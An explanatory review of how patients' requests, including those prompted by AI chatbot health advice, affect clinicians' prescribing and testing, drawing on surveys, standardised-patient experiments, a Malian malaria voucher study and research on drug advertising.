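# Patient Demand Created by AI Health Advice and Its Effect on Clinical Decisions

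## What is patient demand pressure, and how many patients now consult AI?

Patient demand pressure is the push a clinician feels to provide care because the patient asks for it or seems to expect it, apart from any clinical reason. Doctors complained of it long before public chatbots built on large language models existed. But much of the public can now describe symptoms to a chatbot and within seconds get a detailed answer that may name a drug, a scan or a specialist. Clinicians have begun to report that some patients bring these answers to the visit. The worry is that clinicians will then provide care these patients do not need.

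In an ordinary case, a 45-year-old woman has had a cough for a week but has no fever, shortness of breath or lung disease. She describes the cough to a chatbot and reads about bronchitis and an antibiotic in its answer. Two days later she asks her general practitioner (GP) for an antibiotic. The GP hears nothing unusual in her chest and thinks the cough will clear up by itself. Another patient's lower back has ached since he moved a sofa two weeks ago. His legs are neither numb nor weak, but he wants a referral for an MRI scan after reading about one in a chatbot's answer.

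Neither story depends on AI. *Context and general practitioner decision-making*, a review of research on antibiotic prescribing, includes a vignette about a patient who has had a niggling cough for just over a week and whose husband has looked up her symptoms on the internet. Her GP thinks she probably doesn't need antibiotics. The patient worries that her husband will be unhappy if she comes home with nothing, the weekend is close, and another doctor at the practice always prescribes. The situation would be much the same if her husband had asked a chatbot.

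### Requests, expectations and unneeded care

A request is a patient's explicit statement that they want a test, drug or referral, whether named ("an MRI") or general ("some tests"). In *A taxonomy of requests by patients*, Kravitz (1999) worked from a similar definition by Uhlmann and colleagues, who separated a patient's desires from those the patient communicates to the physician. An expectation is what the patient hopes to receive, whether or not they say so. A perceived expectation is the clinician's guess at that hope, which the clinician cannot observe.

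Clinicians often misjudge what patients want. *Why Do Physicians Prescribe Antibiotics?*, a review of European research, cites a study in which paediatricians believed in 24% of cases that parents expected antibiotics when the parents indicated that they did not. Clinicians can therefore feel pressure that patients are not applying. The same could easily happen when a patient mentions ChatGPT, because the patient may only want someone to explain its answer while the doctor may hear a demand.

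Researchers often have to rely on clinicians' reports to measure patient pressure. *Intrinsic and external determinants of antibiotic prescribing*, a study of primary care in the Chinese province of Hubei, asked prescribers what percentage of their patients expect antibiotics and how often that expectation sways them, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The study multiplied the two answers to produce a score. A doctor who thinks 60% of patients expect antibiotics and rates their influence at 0.5 scores 30 out of 100. The score measures how much pressure doctors feel and admit to, but not what their patients wanted.

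An AI-backed request is one that the patient formed or strengthened by consulting an AI system. The definition includes strengthened requests because the coughing woman may already have wanted an antibiotic before she consulted one. Prescribers in *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of an antimicrobial stewardship program* reported that patients asked for antibiotics because they had felt better after taking them before, and one prescriber gave bronchitis as an example. The study was about antibiotic stewardship, which means organised efforts to limit antibiotics to the patients who benefit from them. People who work in stewardship have dealt with patients' requests for years, so their experience is an obvious place to look for remedies.

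Unneeded care, which researchers also call low-value care, is care whose expected benefit to the patient does not exceed its expected harm and cost. These expectations depend on what the clinician could know at the time, so a normal result does not by itself make a scan unneeded. They also depend on the patient's condition. The man with the sore back would urgently need the same MRI if he lost feeling in his legs.

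### Information and pressure

A patient's request puts pressure on a clinician when it makes it harder to say no, but not when it only provides new clinical information.

Suppose talking to the chatbot had reminded the woman that she coughed up blood on Tuesday, and she now tells the GP this and asks for a chest X-ray. The GP needs that information, and ordering the X-ray in response would be good care. Now suppose instead that she has nothing to add about her symptoms, but says she read that she needs an antibiotic and would be upset to leave without one. The GP has learned nothing more about her lungs but will find it harder to refuse.

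Let *b* be the net benefit the clinician expects for the patient, meaning benefit minus harm and cost. Let *r* be the burden of refusing on the clinician, in time, argument or a lost patient. A clinician who considers only the patient provides the requested care when *b* > 0. One who also considers the burden of refusing provides it when *b* + *r* > 0. Information changes *b*, up or down, while pressure raises *r*. Pressure produces unneeded care when *b* is zero or negative but *b* + *r* is positive.

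This is a simplification, but it implies that pressure should affect close decisions first. A GP who thinks an antibiotic would do slightly more harm than good may well prescribe it under pressure, but will not prescribe chemotherapy for a cough, however firmly the patient asks.

The distinction is less clear when two treatments are about equally good, because a request tells the clinician what the patient wants, and that preference should count towards *b*. The coughing woman's preference adds little to *b*, since wanting an antibiotic does not make it work against a virus.

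Some evidence suggests that doctors respond differently to direct requests and suggested diagnoses. *Combined assessment of clinical and patient factors on doctors' decisions*, a study of family physicians, found that patients who directly requested antibiotics were more likely to get them, and that a direct request not to prescribe cut the chance to about a third. Patients who only suggested a diagnosis ("I must have bronchitis") were not significantly more likely to get the drug. The proposed explanation is that a doctor can answer a suggested diagnosis by pointing out that bronchitis is usually viral and passes by itself, whereas a direct request creates a conflict that doctors prefer to avoid. This doesn't fully fit the results, because patients who stressed how ill they were did not get significantly more antibiotics either, though at least some of them were presumably giving the doctor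 real information.

The distinction also limits what anyone can conclude from counting tests. If patients who consult AI get more tests, it might be because they push harder or because they describe their symptoms better, and the count alone can't show which.

Medicine is open to both effects because of how it divides knowledge and control between patient and clinician. The patient cannot readily judge whether she needs an antibiotic, and often cannot tell afterwards whether she needed it, because the cough goes away with or without the pills. (Economists call this kind of service a credence good.) She depends on the clinician's judgement, and the clinician depends on her for the history of the illness, so what she says can legitimately change the decision. The clinician also controls access. In most countries the patient cannot legally buy the antibiotic without a prescription, and the man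 will usually need a referral for his scan. Anyone who wants the care has to persuade a particular clinician, often in a short appointment, and refusing has drawbacks for that clinician.

In *Why do they do it?*, a study of low-value care, primary care physicians described some patients who arrived expecting a specific procedure, often because it had worked before or because of information they had gathered before the visit. Others expected some procedure but were less particular about which one. One physician complained that many patients "act as if they are ordering some sort of merchandise."

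### How many people ask AI about their health

Several organisations have polled the public about using AI for health information since late 2025. In the United States, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked in May how often people do this. An earlier KFF poll (2026) asked whether they had done so in the past year. The survey behind Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* offered respondents eight possible reasons for using a chatbot and counted anyone who picked at least one. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a survey the non-profit ran with the pollster Gallup. In Britain, King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) draws on an online panel.

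| Survey | Fieldwork | Adults surveyed | What respondents reported | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Health | Oct–Dec 2025 | 5,660 (US) | Having used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF | Feb–Mar 2026 | 1,343 (US) | Using AI for health advice in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | 2,480 (US) | Using AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | 3,488 (US) | Ever using a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |
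| King's College London | March 2026 | 2,093 (UK) | Using a chatbot for health advice in addition to a GP or other NHS service | 25% |
| King's College London | March 2026 | 2,093 (UK) | Using a chatbot for health advice instead of a GP or other NHS service | 15% |

Somewhere between a quarter and a third of American adults have consulted AI for health advice. If 29% do it every month, we would expect the share who did it at any point in a year to be well above 32%, because that share should also include occasional users. Each KFF poll has a margin of error of three points, which explains part of the discrepancy, and people may also overstate their use more when describing a habit than when recalling a particular year. The upward trend is much clearer than the current level, as KFF put monthly use at 17% in June 2024.

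YouGov found that only 8% of Americans turn to AI first for health information, compared with 24% who go first to a search engine and 22% to a health professional. Pew Research Center found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for health information, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over, who tend to see doctors more. The age gap may be narrowing, since NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the biggest recent increases among people aged 45 and over and first-time users.

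OpenAI publishes its own counts of ChatGPT users. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported more than 800 million regular users worldwide, a quarter of whom, or something over 200 million people, asked about healthcare in any given week. In July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the weekly number above 300 million. If the company counted the same way both times, the number grew by about half in six months. The July figure comes from a product announcement and includes people building a healthier routine as well as people preparing for an appointment, so it gives little indication of how many users were about to see a doctor.

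What people ask AI matters more here than how many ask, because questions about symptoms or treatment are more likely to lead to requests than questions about recipes. In KFF's March poll, 27% of all adults had used AI in the past year to look up symptoms or physical conditions, 19% to understand or compare treatments, and 16% to help decide whether to seek care. Pew Research Center similarly found that 25% had used a chatbot to work out what was causing symptoms and 22% to learn about treatments. People also commonly use AI to interpret results, and 41% of the AI health users in KFF's poll had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Answers that draw on a patient's own records may be harder for a clinician to dismiss as generic.

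KFF reported that 29% of adults had used AI for physical health in the past year and that 58% of those later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Multiplying the two gives about 17% of adults, or one in six, who consulted AI and then a clinician at least once in the year. West Health and Gallup's most quoted figure, that 59% of recent users research on their own before seeing a doctor, is weaker evidence of consultations because respondents were giving a reason for using AI, and some may not have had a visit coming up. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 46% of users said AI had made them more confident when talking with or questioning a provider, which bears more directly on demand pressure. That confidence might help a patient explain a symptom properly or insist on an antibiotic.

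AI also leads some people not to seek care. In the United States, 14% of recent users told West Health and Gallup that AI advice had led them not to see a provider they would otherwise have seen, and 19% of users thought AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. In Britain, 21% of those who had used AI for health advice told King's College London that they had at some point decided against seeking professional care because of something a chatbot said, although 76% said a chatbot had at some point encouraged them to seek it. Clinicians see only the patients who come in, so their impression of how AI affects demand leaves out those who were satisfied and stayed home.

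### From a chatbot's answer to unneeded care

All these figures count conversations with AI. For such a conversation to end in unneeded care through patient demand, four things have to happen in turn:

1. The AI system suggests some form of care, such as an antibiotic for the woman's cough.
2. The patient asks a clinician for it.
3. The clinician provides it.
4. The care was not needed.

A conversation with AI leads to unneeded care only if all four links in the chain hold. Even if each link held half the time when the earlier ones did, only one conversation in sixteen would end in unneeded care. With hundreds of millions of people asking every week, that could still be a great deal of care. But evidence about a single link, such as a chatbot that recommends too many scans, does not establish that patients receive care they don't need.

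Multiplying the links also overstates AI's part in the outcome. The woman might have asked for an antibiotic anyway because one seemed to work last winter, and the GP might have prescribed it without being asked. The effect of AI is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. That difference can be negative. If the chatbot had answered that most coughs like hers clear up on their own, she might never have mentioned antibiotics. AI may also increase some kinds of care and reduce others. In a 2025 randomised trial in a Chinese hospital, patients who were offered a chatbot before their visit received fewer prescriptions but more tests.

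## How much does a patient's request change what the doctor does?

Doctors prescribe drugs more often to patients who ask for them, but this doesn't show that the request caused the prescription, since people tend to ask for antidepressants when they are depressed. To measure the effect of the request itself, researchers need the same patient to visit many doctors, asking for the drug in some visits and not in others. Real patients can't do that, so several research teams have used standardised patients, who are trained actors presenting the same scripted case to every doctor.

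### Asking for an antidepressant

In the best-known of these experiments, *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants* (2005), Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues sent actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 primary care doctors in Sacramento, San Francisco and Rochester, New York. The doctors had agreed to take part in a study but did not know when an actor would come, and they suspected an actor in 13% of visits.

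The actors played two women. One was 48 and had major depression. Her mood had been getting worse for a month, she no longer enjoyed anything, woke too early and had little appetite. The other was 45 and had adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to a stressful event. She had accepted a voluntary layoff rather than relocate, and now felt tired and had trouble falling asleep a few nights a week. In *What Are the Public Health Effects of Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertising?* (2006), a printed debate with Almasi, Stafford and Mansfield, Kravitz explained that major depression calls for treatment, referral or close follow-up, whereas supportive counselling and watchful waiting might be enough for adjustment disorder.

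In about a third of the visits the actor mentioned a television advertisement and asked for Paxil, a brand of the antidepressant paroxetine. In another third she mentioned a television programme about depression and asked for medicine that might help, without naming any. In the remaining visits she asked for nothing. Each doctor saw one woman with each condition.

| What the patient asked for | Given an antidepressant (major depression) | Given an antidepressant (adjustment disorder) | Given minimally acceptable care (major depression) |
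|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 10% | 56% |
| Medicine in general | 76% | 39% | 98% |
| Paxil | 53% | 55% | 90% |

Kravitz and colleagues counted care as minimally acceptable if the doctor offered an antidepressant, a mental health referral or another appointment within two weeks. Among women with major depression, 44% of those who asked for nothing did not receive even this, while almost all of those who asked for medicine did. A request of a sentence or two therefore brought a large benefit.

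The same requests also led doctors to prescribe antidepressants to women who probably didn't need them. Among women with adjustment disorder, doctors prescribed an antidepressant to a tenth of those who made no request and more than half of those who asked for Paxil. Kravitz described these prescriptions as at the very margins of clinical appropriateness.

A good doctor should treat the two women differently, and the table also shows how well the doctors did this. When the patient asked for nothing, they prescribed an antidepressant to the more seriously ill woman 21 percentage points more often. When she asked for medicine in general, the gap grew to 37 points. When she asked for Paxil, the gap disappeared, and about half the women got an antidepressant whichever illness they had. Each percentage is based on only about 50 visits, so it could be off by up to 14 points either way. Chance could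 explain why Paxil requests led to more prescriptions than general ones for adjustment disorder (55% against 39%), but it could not plausibly explain the rise from 10% when the patient asked for nothing.

Ronald Epstein, one of the researchers, told CBS News that the results reflected a difference between information and promotion. He said doctors prescribed correctly more often after a general request and incorrectly more often when the patient asked for Paxil by name. His explanation may be right, but the woman who asked for Paxil also cited an advertisement, while the woman who made a general request cited an informational programme. The trial therefore cannot show whether doctors were reacting to the brand name or to the patient's source of information. This matters for AI because a patient may well ask for a particular drug after reading a chatbot's comparison of several, with no advertisement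 involved.

Requests also affected how doctors evaluated and diagnosed patients. *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression* (deGier, 2006) describes a later analysis led by Mitchell Feldman, another of the researchers. Doctors evaluated patients for depression more thoroughly after a general request than after a request for a brand or no request, and general requests made them more likely to ask about suicide. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) reported that doctors also recorded a mental health diagnosis more often when the patient had asked for medication (88% versus 65% for major depression, and 50% versus 18% for adjustment disorder).

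The doctors may have made those diagnoses because the request worked as information, prompting them to consider depression in a woman who had also complained of a sore wrist or back. Or they may have agreed to the drug first and then written down a diagnosis to justify it. The questions about suicide support the first explanation, at least for general requests, because a doctor who only wanted to placate a patient would have little reason to ask them. The actors' requests could have changed the expected benefit *b* as well as the burden of refusing *r*, and the trial measured only the combined effect of the two changes.

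All the actors were white, middle-aged women who were strangers to the doctor. A GP may find it easier, or much harder, to say no to someone she has known for ten years.

### A different drug or an extra one

Most patients in pain will get something for it whether they ask or not, so a request may only change which drug they get. McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2014) showed videos of actors playing patients to 192 primary care doctors from six American states and asked how they would treat each case. One patient had new symptoms that strongly suggested sciatica, and half the doctors saw a version in which he brought up oxycodone, a strong opioid. Another had long-standing knee arthritis and, in half the videos, asked for Celebrex, a brand of anti-inflammatory drug. In the other versions, the patients wanted something to help with the pain.

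Of the doctors who saw the patient request oxycodone, 19.8% said they would prescribe it, compared with 1% of the others. For Celebrex the figures were 53% and 24%. The Celebrex request changed more decisions (29 in every hundred, against 19), although the oxycodone request increased prescribing by a larger factor, about twenty. This is roughly what one would expect if requests mostly change decisions that were already close. Celebrex was already a common choice for an arthritic knee, while four out of five doctors would not prescribe oxycodone for a new case of sciatica even when the patient asked for it.

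Much of the effect was substitution of one drug for another. Patients who asked for Celebrex were much less likely to get an older, non-selective anti-inflammatory, and those who mentioned oxycodone were less likely to get a weak opioid. Fischer, McKinlay and colleagues (2017), in *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior*, reported that 66% of doctors who saw the oxycodone version would prescribe any opioid, compared with 55% of the other doctors. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 96 doctors in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 25 points, so it does not rule out extra opioid prescriptions. Even where the request only replaced a weak opioid with a strong one, it increased the patient's risk, which a count of prescriptions would miss.

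Fischer and colleagues also published the wording of the oxycodone request, in which the patient never directly asks for the drug. He says that his wife had some oxycodone left over from dental surgery and that he took one last night, and adds, "it really worked. I was amazed." This strongly hints that he wants oxycodone, but it also gives the doctor some clinical information, since it reports that a tablet relieved the pain. An explicit request might have been more or less effective.

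It might well have done worse, since even the hint made some doctors suspicious. Of those who heard it, 21% listed drug-seeking as a possible diagnosis, compared with 3% of those who heard only a general request for help. Yet the suspicious doctors were about as willing as the others to prescribe oxycodone (9% against 11%), though the study included only 23 of them, so this may not mean much.

The doctors in this experiment knew they were being studied, and they reported what they would do for a patient in a video rather than treating a real one. The requests still clearly changed their answers, which suggests that pressure doesn't work only through the unpleasantness of refusing someone face to face. Perhaps the doctors imagined the awkward conversation, or answered out of habit as they would in their own practices. Or perhaps they thought a patient's preference was a good reason to choose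 one painkiller over another, which is a defensible view for Celebrex.

### Doctors' doubts about what they prescribed

Experiments with actors can't show how often real patients ask for drugs, or what doctors think of the prescriptions they then write. *How does direct-to-consumer advertising (DTCA) affect prescribing?* (Mintzes, Barer and colleagues, 2003) surveyed 1,431 patients and their 78 doctors in Sacramento, where companies may advertise prescription drugs to the public, and in Vancouver, where most such advertising is illegal. Patients filled in a questionnaire in the waiting room. Right after the visit, the doctor listed any new drugs prescribed, noted whether the patient had asked for each one, and rated how likely they would be to prescribe it to a similar patient with the same condition ("very likely", "possibly" or "unlikely").

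In Sacramento 7.2% of patients asked for an advertised drug, compared with 3.3% in Vancouver. Doctors in the two cities responded similarly to these requests, supplying the drug to 78% of the patients who asked in Sacramento and 72% in Vancouver. But only 25 patients in Vancouver asked, so the survey could have missed quite a large difference in how doctors responded.

The doctors expressed doubt, by answering "possibly" or "unlikely", about 50.0% of the advertised drugs they prescribed on request, but only 12.4% of the drugs that patients had not asked for. Most of this gap seems to be linked to the request itself, and little of it to advertising. Subtracting the advertised drugs from the published totals leaves 83 prescriptions for other requested drugs, and doctors doubted 32 of them, or 39%.

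An answer of "possibly" does not mean that the prescription was a mistake. A doctor choosing between two equally good allergy tablets might answer "possibly" for either one and let the patient's preference decide. Mintzes and colleagues did not judge whether the drugs were appropriate, but their figures suggest that doctors often prescribed requested drugs that would not have been their own first choice.

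In the survey, 86.5% of patients who requested advertised drugs received a new prescription, compared with 26.2% of patients who requested no drug. Patients who requested advertised drugs were therefore a little over three times as likely to receive one. Mintzes and colleagues wrote that they were nearly 17 times as likely, but that figure is an odds ratio, and odds ratios greatly exaggerate a difference in likelihood when the outcome is common.

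The survey's gap of 60 percentage points overstates the effect of asking, because patients who ask for a drug usually have something they want treated, while many of the others have come for a check-up or a form. The largest gap that Kravitz and colleagues produced by changing only the request was 45 points. The two studies covered different drugs, so the comparison is loose, but a smaller gap is what one would expect if part of the survey's gap comes from differences between the patients who ask and those who don't.

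The doctors were also volunteers. In Vancouver, only 22% of the eligible doctors the researchers picked at random agreed to take part, and the rest of the Vancouver group were practice partners of those who agreed.

### Separating the patient's wishes from the doctor's

A doctor who prescribes what a patient asks for may have wanted to prescribe it anyway, because she thought it would help or because her clinic makes money from it. Lopez, Sautmann and Schaner (2022), in *Does Patient Demand Contribute to the Overuse of Prescription Drugs?*, designed an experiment to distinguish the effect of the patient's request from those of medical judgment and profit. They ran it with 2,055 real patients at 60 public clinics in and around Bamako, Mali.

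The patients had acute illnesses, and the treatment studied was for malaria. Under Mali's guidelines, doctors should prescribe an antimalarial only after a positive malaria test. But they prescribed antimalarials to 58% of the patients who did not have malaria when a surveyor tested them at home the next day.

The researchers introduced vouchers for free tablets against simple malaria. On some days they gave a voucher to every patient, and on others they gave the vouchers to the doctor, who could offer them to patients or say nothing. They paid the clinics the normal retail price for the tablets, so the clinics earned the same from the tablets in either case.

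A doctor who does not mind refusing patients will use the vouchers for the people she thinks should have the tablets, no matter who holds the vouchers. If doctors use more vouchers when patients know about them, then they must mind refusing a patient who knows. Lopez and colleagues call this a gatekeeping cost, and it is essentially the *r* of the previous section.

Their model also gives a reason why *r* should change. It treats the gatekeeping cost as a fraction *g* of what the patient loses by not getting the treatment he most wants. When the only choice is between tablets and nothing, this comes to roughly

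*r* = *g* × (what the tablets are worth to the patient − what he expects to pay),

or zero if he would not want them at that price. A man who thinks he probably doesn't have malaria may not want to spend money on tablets, and will leave quite happily without them. Once he knows they are free he may want them after all, and the doctor has to talk him out of it. His chance of having malaria is the same as before.

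Patients were 9 percentage points more likely to use a voucher on days when they were given one directly, an increase of 35%. On those days, doctors were 4 percentage points more likely to prescribe an antimalarial, and patients were 6 percentage points more likely to buy one.

A profit motive among doctors could also explain the difference in voucher use. The vouchers did not cover treatment for severe malaria, which usually means injections and costs more than twice as much, so a doctor might have hidden them to sell the expensive treatment. Lopez and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. Clinics did not earn more on the days when doctors controlled the vouchers, and patients bought less of the severe treatment under both arrangements than on ordinary days. The extra antimalarials went entirely to the patients with the fewest malaria symptoms, the people a doctor would most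 want to send home without tablets. Their purchases rose by 9 points.

This is the best evidence that patients can push doctors into care the doctors would rather not give. But the effect, an extra 4 percentage points of prescribing, is small compared with the 58% of malaria-free patients who got a prescription on ordinary days. Patient pressure may also explain some of that 58%, since more than half of patients told surveyors before the consultation that they thought they had malaria. The experiment doesn't capture this, because it measures only the pressure that the vouchers added.

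The voucher study also varied what patients knew, not what they said. Some presumably showed the doctor the voucher, while others may have said nothing and left the doctor to guess what they wanted. Chatbots don't hand out free tablets, but they may also take away the doctor's advantage of knowing about options the patient doesn't. The GP who sees the man with the sore back can normally avoid an argument about MRI scans by not mentioning them, but she can't if he has already read about them.

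A study of Chinese hospitals suggests that doctors' financial incentives mattered more than patients' requests. In *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China*, Currie, Lin and Meng (2014) used simulated patients to separate the effect of patient demand from that of the money doctors could make by prescribing. According to Lopez and colleagues, patients who directly asked for an antibiotic were more likely to get a prescription, but the effect disappeared when they indicated that they would buy the drug outside the hospital pharmacy.

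To describe this, the rule for when a doctor provides care needs another term, *m*, for whatever the doctor or the hospital gains from the sale. The doctor then prescribes when *b* + *r* + *m* > 0. If a request raised *r* enough to change the decision, it should have worked wherever the patient planned to buy the drug. It worked only when *m* was positive, which suggests that the request mostly gave doctors an easy chance to make a sale they wanted to make. But a patient who plans to buy elsewhere may also seem less likely to return, so the doctor might worry less about displeasing her. In that case, removing the sale would have lowered *r* too.

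### Patients who know when antibiotics don't help

An informed patient can also reduce prescribing. In an earlier experiment in China, Currie, Lin and Zhang (*Patient knowledge and antibiotic abuse*, 2011) sent pairs of simulated patients with identical flu-like complaints to the same doctor. In each pair, both patients described their symptoms, but only one asked a question that showed some knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate. Doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics to the patients who asked the question and told them more about possible side effects, but were less courteous to them.

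Currie, Lin and Zhang concluded that antibiotic abuse in China is largely a supply-side phenomenon and is not driven by patients actively demanding the drugs. Their experiment supports the second claim better than the first. The silent patients demanded nothing, so active demand can't explain the antibiotics they received. But doctors may have assumed that these patients wanted antibiotics, just as the paediatricians in the previous section often misread parents. Asking whether antibiotics were really necessary would correct that assumption, and prescribing would fall even if the doctors were only trying to please. Doctors who prescribe for profit might also stop if they thought the patient could tell that the drugs were unnecessary. Both explanations fit this result, so the later experiment with outside pharmacies is better evidence that money mattered.

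Under either explanation, what the patient said determined whether prescribing went up or down. This fits the study of family physicians in the previous section, where direct requests worked in both directions. It also fits the antidepressant trial, in which a general request helped doctors tell a serious illness from a mild one but a request for Paxil did not. Predicting the effect of an AI-backed request therefore requires knowing what the patient said, as well as that they consulted a chatbot and spoke up. The coughing woman might name an antibiotic or ask whether her cough is likely to be viral, and on this evidence the two visits would tend to end differently.

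These experiments all concern drugs, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a patient asks for a scan, a blood test or a referral. Drugs and tests can move in opposite directions, as they did in the Chinese hospital trial from the previous section. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial's chatbot usually attached warnings to medicines but recommended tests without reservation.

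## What do drug advertising and internet access do to the care people receive?

The actors in Kravitz's antidepressant trial were following a script when they asked for Paxil. Outside an experiment, advertising has to persuade people to ask, and only about 7% of the patients Mintzes and colleagues surveyed in Sacramento asked for an advertised drug. Advertising's effect on a whole population therefore depends on how many people ask, as well as on how doctors respond.

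Television advertising of prescription drugs grew quickly in the United States after 1997, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped requiring commercials to include nearly everything on a drug's label. Alpert, Lakdawalla and Sood (2023), in *Prescription Drug Advertising and Drug Utilization*, report that yearly spending on advertising to the public rose from $150 million in 1993 to $6 billion in 2016. Spending on prescription drugs also rose steeply over those years, but this doesn't show that advertising caused the increase.

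Companies often advertise in markets where they expect sales to grow anyway. Many campaigns begin soon after a drug's launch, when sales representatives are also visiting doctors and articles about the drug are appearing in medical journals. Sales will then rise even if the advertising influences no patients. Advertising can also look useless even when it works, because a company that is about to lose customers to a rival may advertise just to keep its sales level. Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't has a similar flaw, since people who feel ill have more reason both to ask a chatbot and to see a doctor.

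To avoid this problem, researchers have looked for cases where some people saw more advertising than others for reasons unrelated to their demand for the drug.

### American commercials in Canada

Canada bans advertisements that give both a drug's brand name and what it treats, but Canadians can see them on American television. English-speaking Canadians watch much more of it, with foreign programmes making up about 30% of their viewing, compared with under 5% for French speakers. *Effect of illicit direct to consumer advertising on use of etanercept* (Law, Majumdar and Soumerai, 2008) used this difference to test whether the advertisements increase prescriptions. If they do, an American campaign should raise prescriptions in the eight mainly English-speaking provinces and leave Quebec largely unaffected. Law and colleagues used data from about 2,700 pharmacies to track the gap in prescriptions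 between those provinces and Quebec from 2002 to 2006, and checked whether it changed when a campaign began.

Researchers studied three drugs, each with an advertising budget of $194 million to $314 million. Etanercept (Enbrel) treats rheumatoid arthritis, mometasone (Nasonex) is a nasal spray for allergies, and tegaserod (Zelnorm) treated a form of irritable bowel syndrome in women. The campaigns for etanercept and mometasone had no detectable effect. Tegaserod prescriptions jumped by 42% after a campaign in which actresses had messages such as "I feel better" written on their stomachs. In American Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes, they jumped by 56%.

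In absolute terms, the Canadian increase was only about one extra prescription a month for every 18,000 people, and it disappeared within two years although the advertising continued. Law and colleagues think it may have faded partly because the drug disappointed people, since about 17 patients had to take it for one to notice some improvement. Tegaserod later left the market over concerns about its effects on the heart, so the campaign may have harmed some of the extra patients who took it.

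The results for the other two drugs don't rule out an effect of advertising. Canadians saw only some of the American commercials, and Law and colleagues checked American prescriptions only for tegaserod, so heavier exposure might have increased use of the other two. The researchers also counted only prescriptions for the advertised drug. If a woman with hay fever asked about Nasonex and her doctor prescribed a different spray, they would have missed a prescription that the campaign produced.

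### Borders, elections and Medicare

Economists have since found that advertising one drug often increases the use of others. They measured its effects within the United States in three main ways.

Shapiro (2022), in *Promoting Wellness or Waste?*, compared people living on either side of the borders between television markets. Companies buy much of their advertising for a whole market, so neighbours across a border may see different numbers of antidepressant commercials even though they have similar jobs and weather.

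*Ask Your Doctor?* (Sinkinson and Starc, 2017) studied statins, which lower cholesterol, during the 2008 elections, when political campaigns bought so much advertising time that they crowded out drug commercials. The timing varied by state, depending on when each held its primary and how close its races were. Lipitor, one of the two biggest brands, also stopped advertising for several months after Congress objected to its commercials. That pause helped Sinkinson and Starc separate the effect of a drug's own advertising from the effect of its rivals' advertising.

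In 2006, Medicare Part D began insuring Americans aged 65 and over for prescription drugs, and drug companies responded by advertising more in places with many older people. To separate the effect of the advertising from that of the insurance, Alpert and colleagues looked at how prescriptions changed among younger people in those places, who saw the extra commercials but didn't get the new insurance.

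| Study | Drugs | Effect of 10% more advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Shapiro | Antidepressants | 0.3% more new prescriptions |
| Sinkinson and Starc | Statins | 1.4% more revenue for the advertised drug, 0.16% more sales of statins overall |
| Alpert and colleagues | Drugs for five chronic conditions | 5.4% more prescriptions |

Sinkinson and Starc also compared advertising with sales directly, without using the elections. The estimated effect was less than a fifth as large, probably because companies tend to advertise most when their rivals do.

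All three studies find that advertising increases drug use, but their estimates are far apart. Alpert and colleagues think much of the difference arises because they measured how many commercials people watched, while most earlier researchers measured spending, and each extra dollar buys less additional viewing. But Shapiro also measured viewing, and their estimate is about 17 times his. They calculate that other effects of Part D could account for up to 37% of their result, which still leaves a large gap. Some of that gap may arise because Shapiro's figure covers only new prescriptions, whereas Part D increased advertising permanently, and someone who starts a drug for high blood pressure may collect it for years.

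All of these researchers found that advertising helped competitors' products. Shapiro's earlier paper, *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals* (2018), found that commercials for one antidepressant increased demand for its rivals. In the Part D study, advertising of branded drugs increased the use of cheap generics. This is probably because a commercial prompts someone to see a doctor, who may then prescribe a different drug from the one advertised.

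### Whether people needed the extra drugs

Shapiro makes the most favourable case for advertising. He estimated that 10% more antidepressant advertising led to about $32 million of extra prescriptions and saved about $770 million by reducing absence from work. He found no increase in side effects or in patients abandoning treatment. In a summary for the Cato Institute, he acknowledges that the effect on work is difficult to estimate because many other things determine how much people work. A return of $24 for every dollar seems implausibly high, but even a tenth of that benefit would exceed the cost of the prescriptions.

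Sinkinson and Starc simulated a ban on statin advertising in 2008 and found that about 636,500 fewer people would have started a statin that year. Using outside estimates of how well statins work, they calculated that the people who started because of advertising avoided about 7,500 heart attacks. This assumes that statins help these people about as much as they help other patients. To check, they compared the demographics of statin users in markets with more and less advertising and found no difference, but two people of the same age and income can have very different cholesterol levels.

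Alpert and colleagues found signs that patients brought in by advertising benefited less. Only about 32% of them took their medicine regularly, compared with 63% of existing patients. Someone who stops taking a statin after two months has paid for it and gained almost nothing. Even so, they estimated that one more statin commercial per person produced $126 of lifetime health benefits for $106 of spending. That margin is narrow for one of the most cost-effective types of drug, and for a less useful drug the spending could easily exceed the benefits.

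None of these researchers could see whether a particular patient needed treatment, so they inferred it from what happened afterwards or assumed it from what the drug does for patients in general. Their results fit a rule that Kravitz proposed in his 2006 debate with Almasi and colleagues. He argued that advertising tends to help when the illness is serious and the treatment is safe, effective and underused, and tends to do harm when the illness is mild or the treatment is risky, barely effective or overused. Statins are close to his first description and tegaserod is close to his second. An antibiotic for an ordinary cough also fits the second.

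### Broadband and caesarean births

The ordinary internet may be a closer comparison to a chatbot than drug advertising is, because a chatbot's answer is not usually an advertisement. Amaral-Garcia, Nardotto and colleagues (2020), in *Mums Go Online*, studied whether broadband changed how women in England gave birth between 2000 and 2011. Caesareans had no sponsor comparable to a drug company. NHS doctors and midwives earned the same salary for either kind of birth, and hospitals had fixed budgets, so they had a reason to avoid the more expensive operation. The financial gain *m* from a caesarean was therefore zero or slightly negative.

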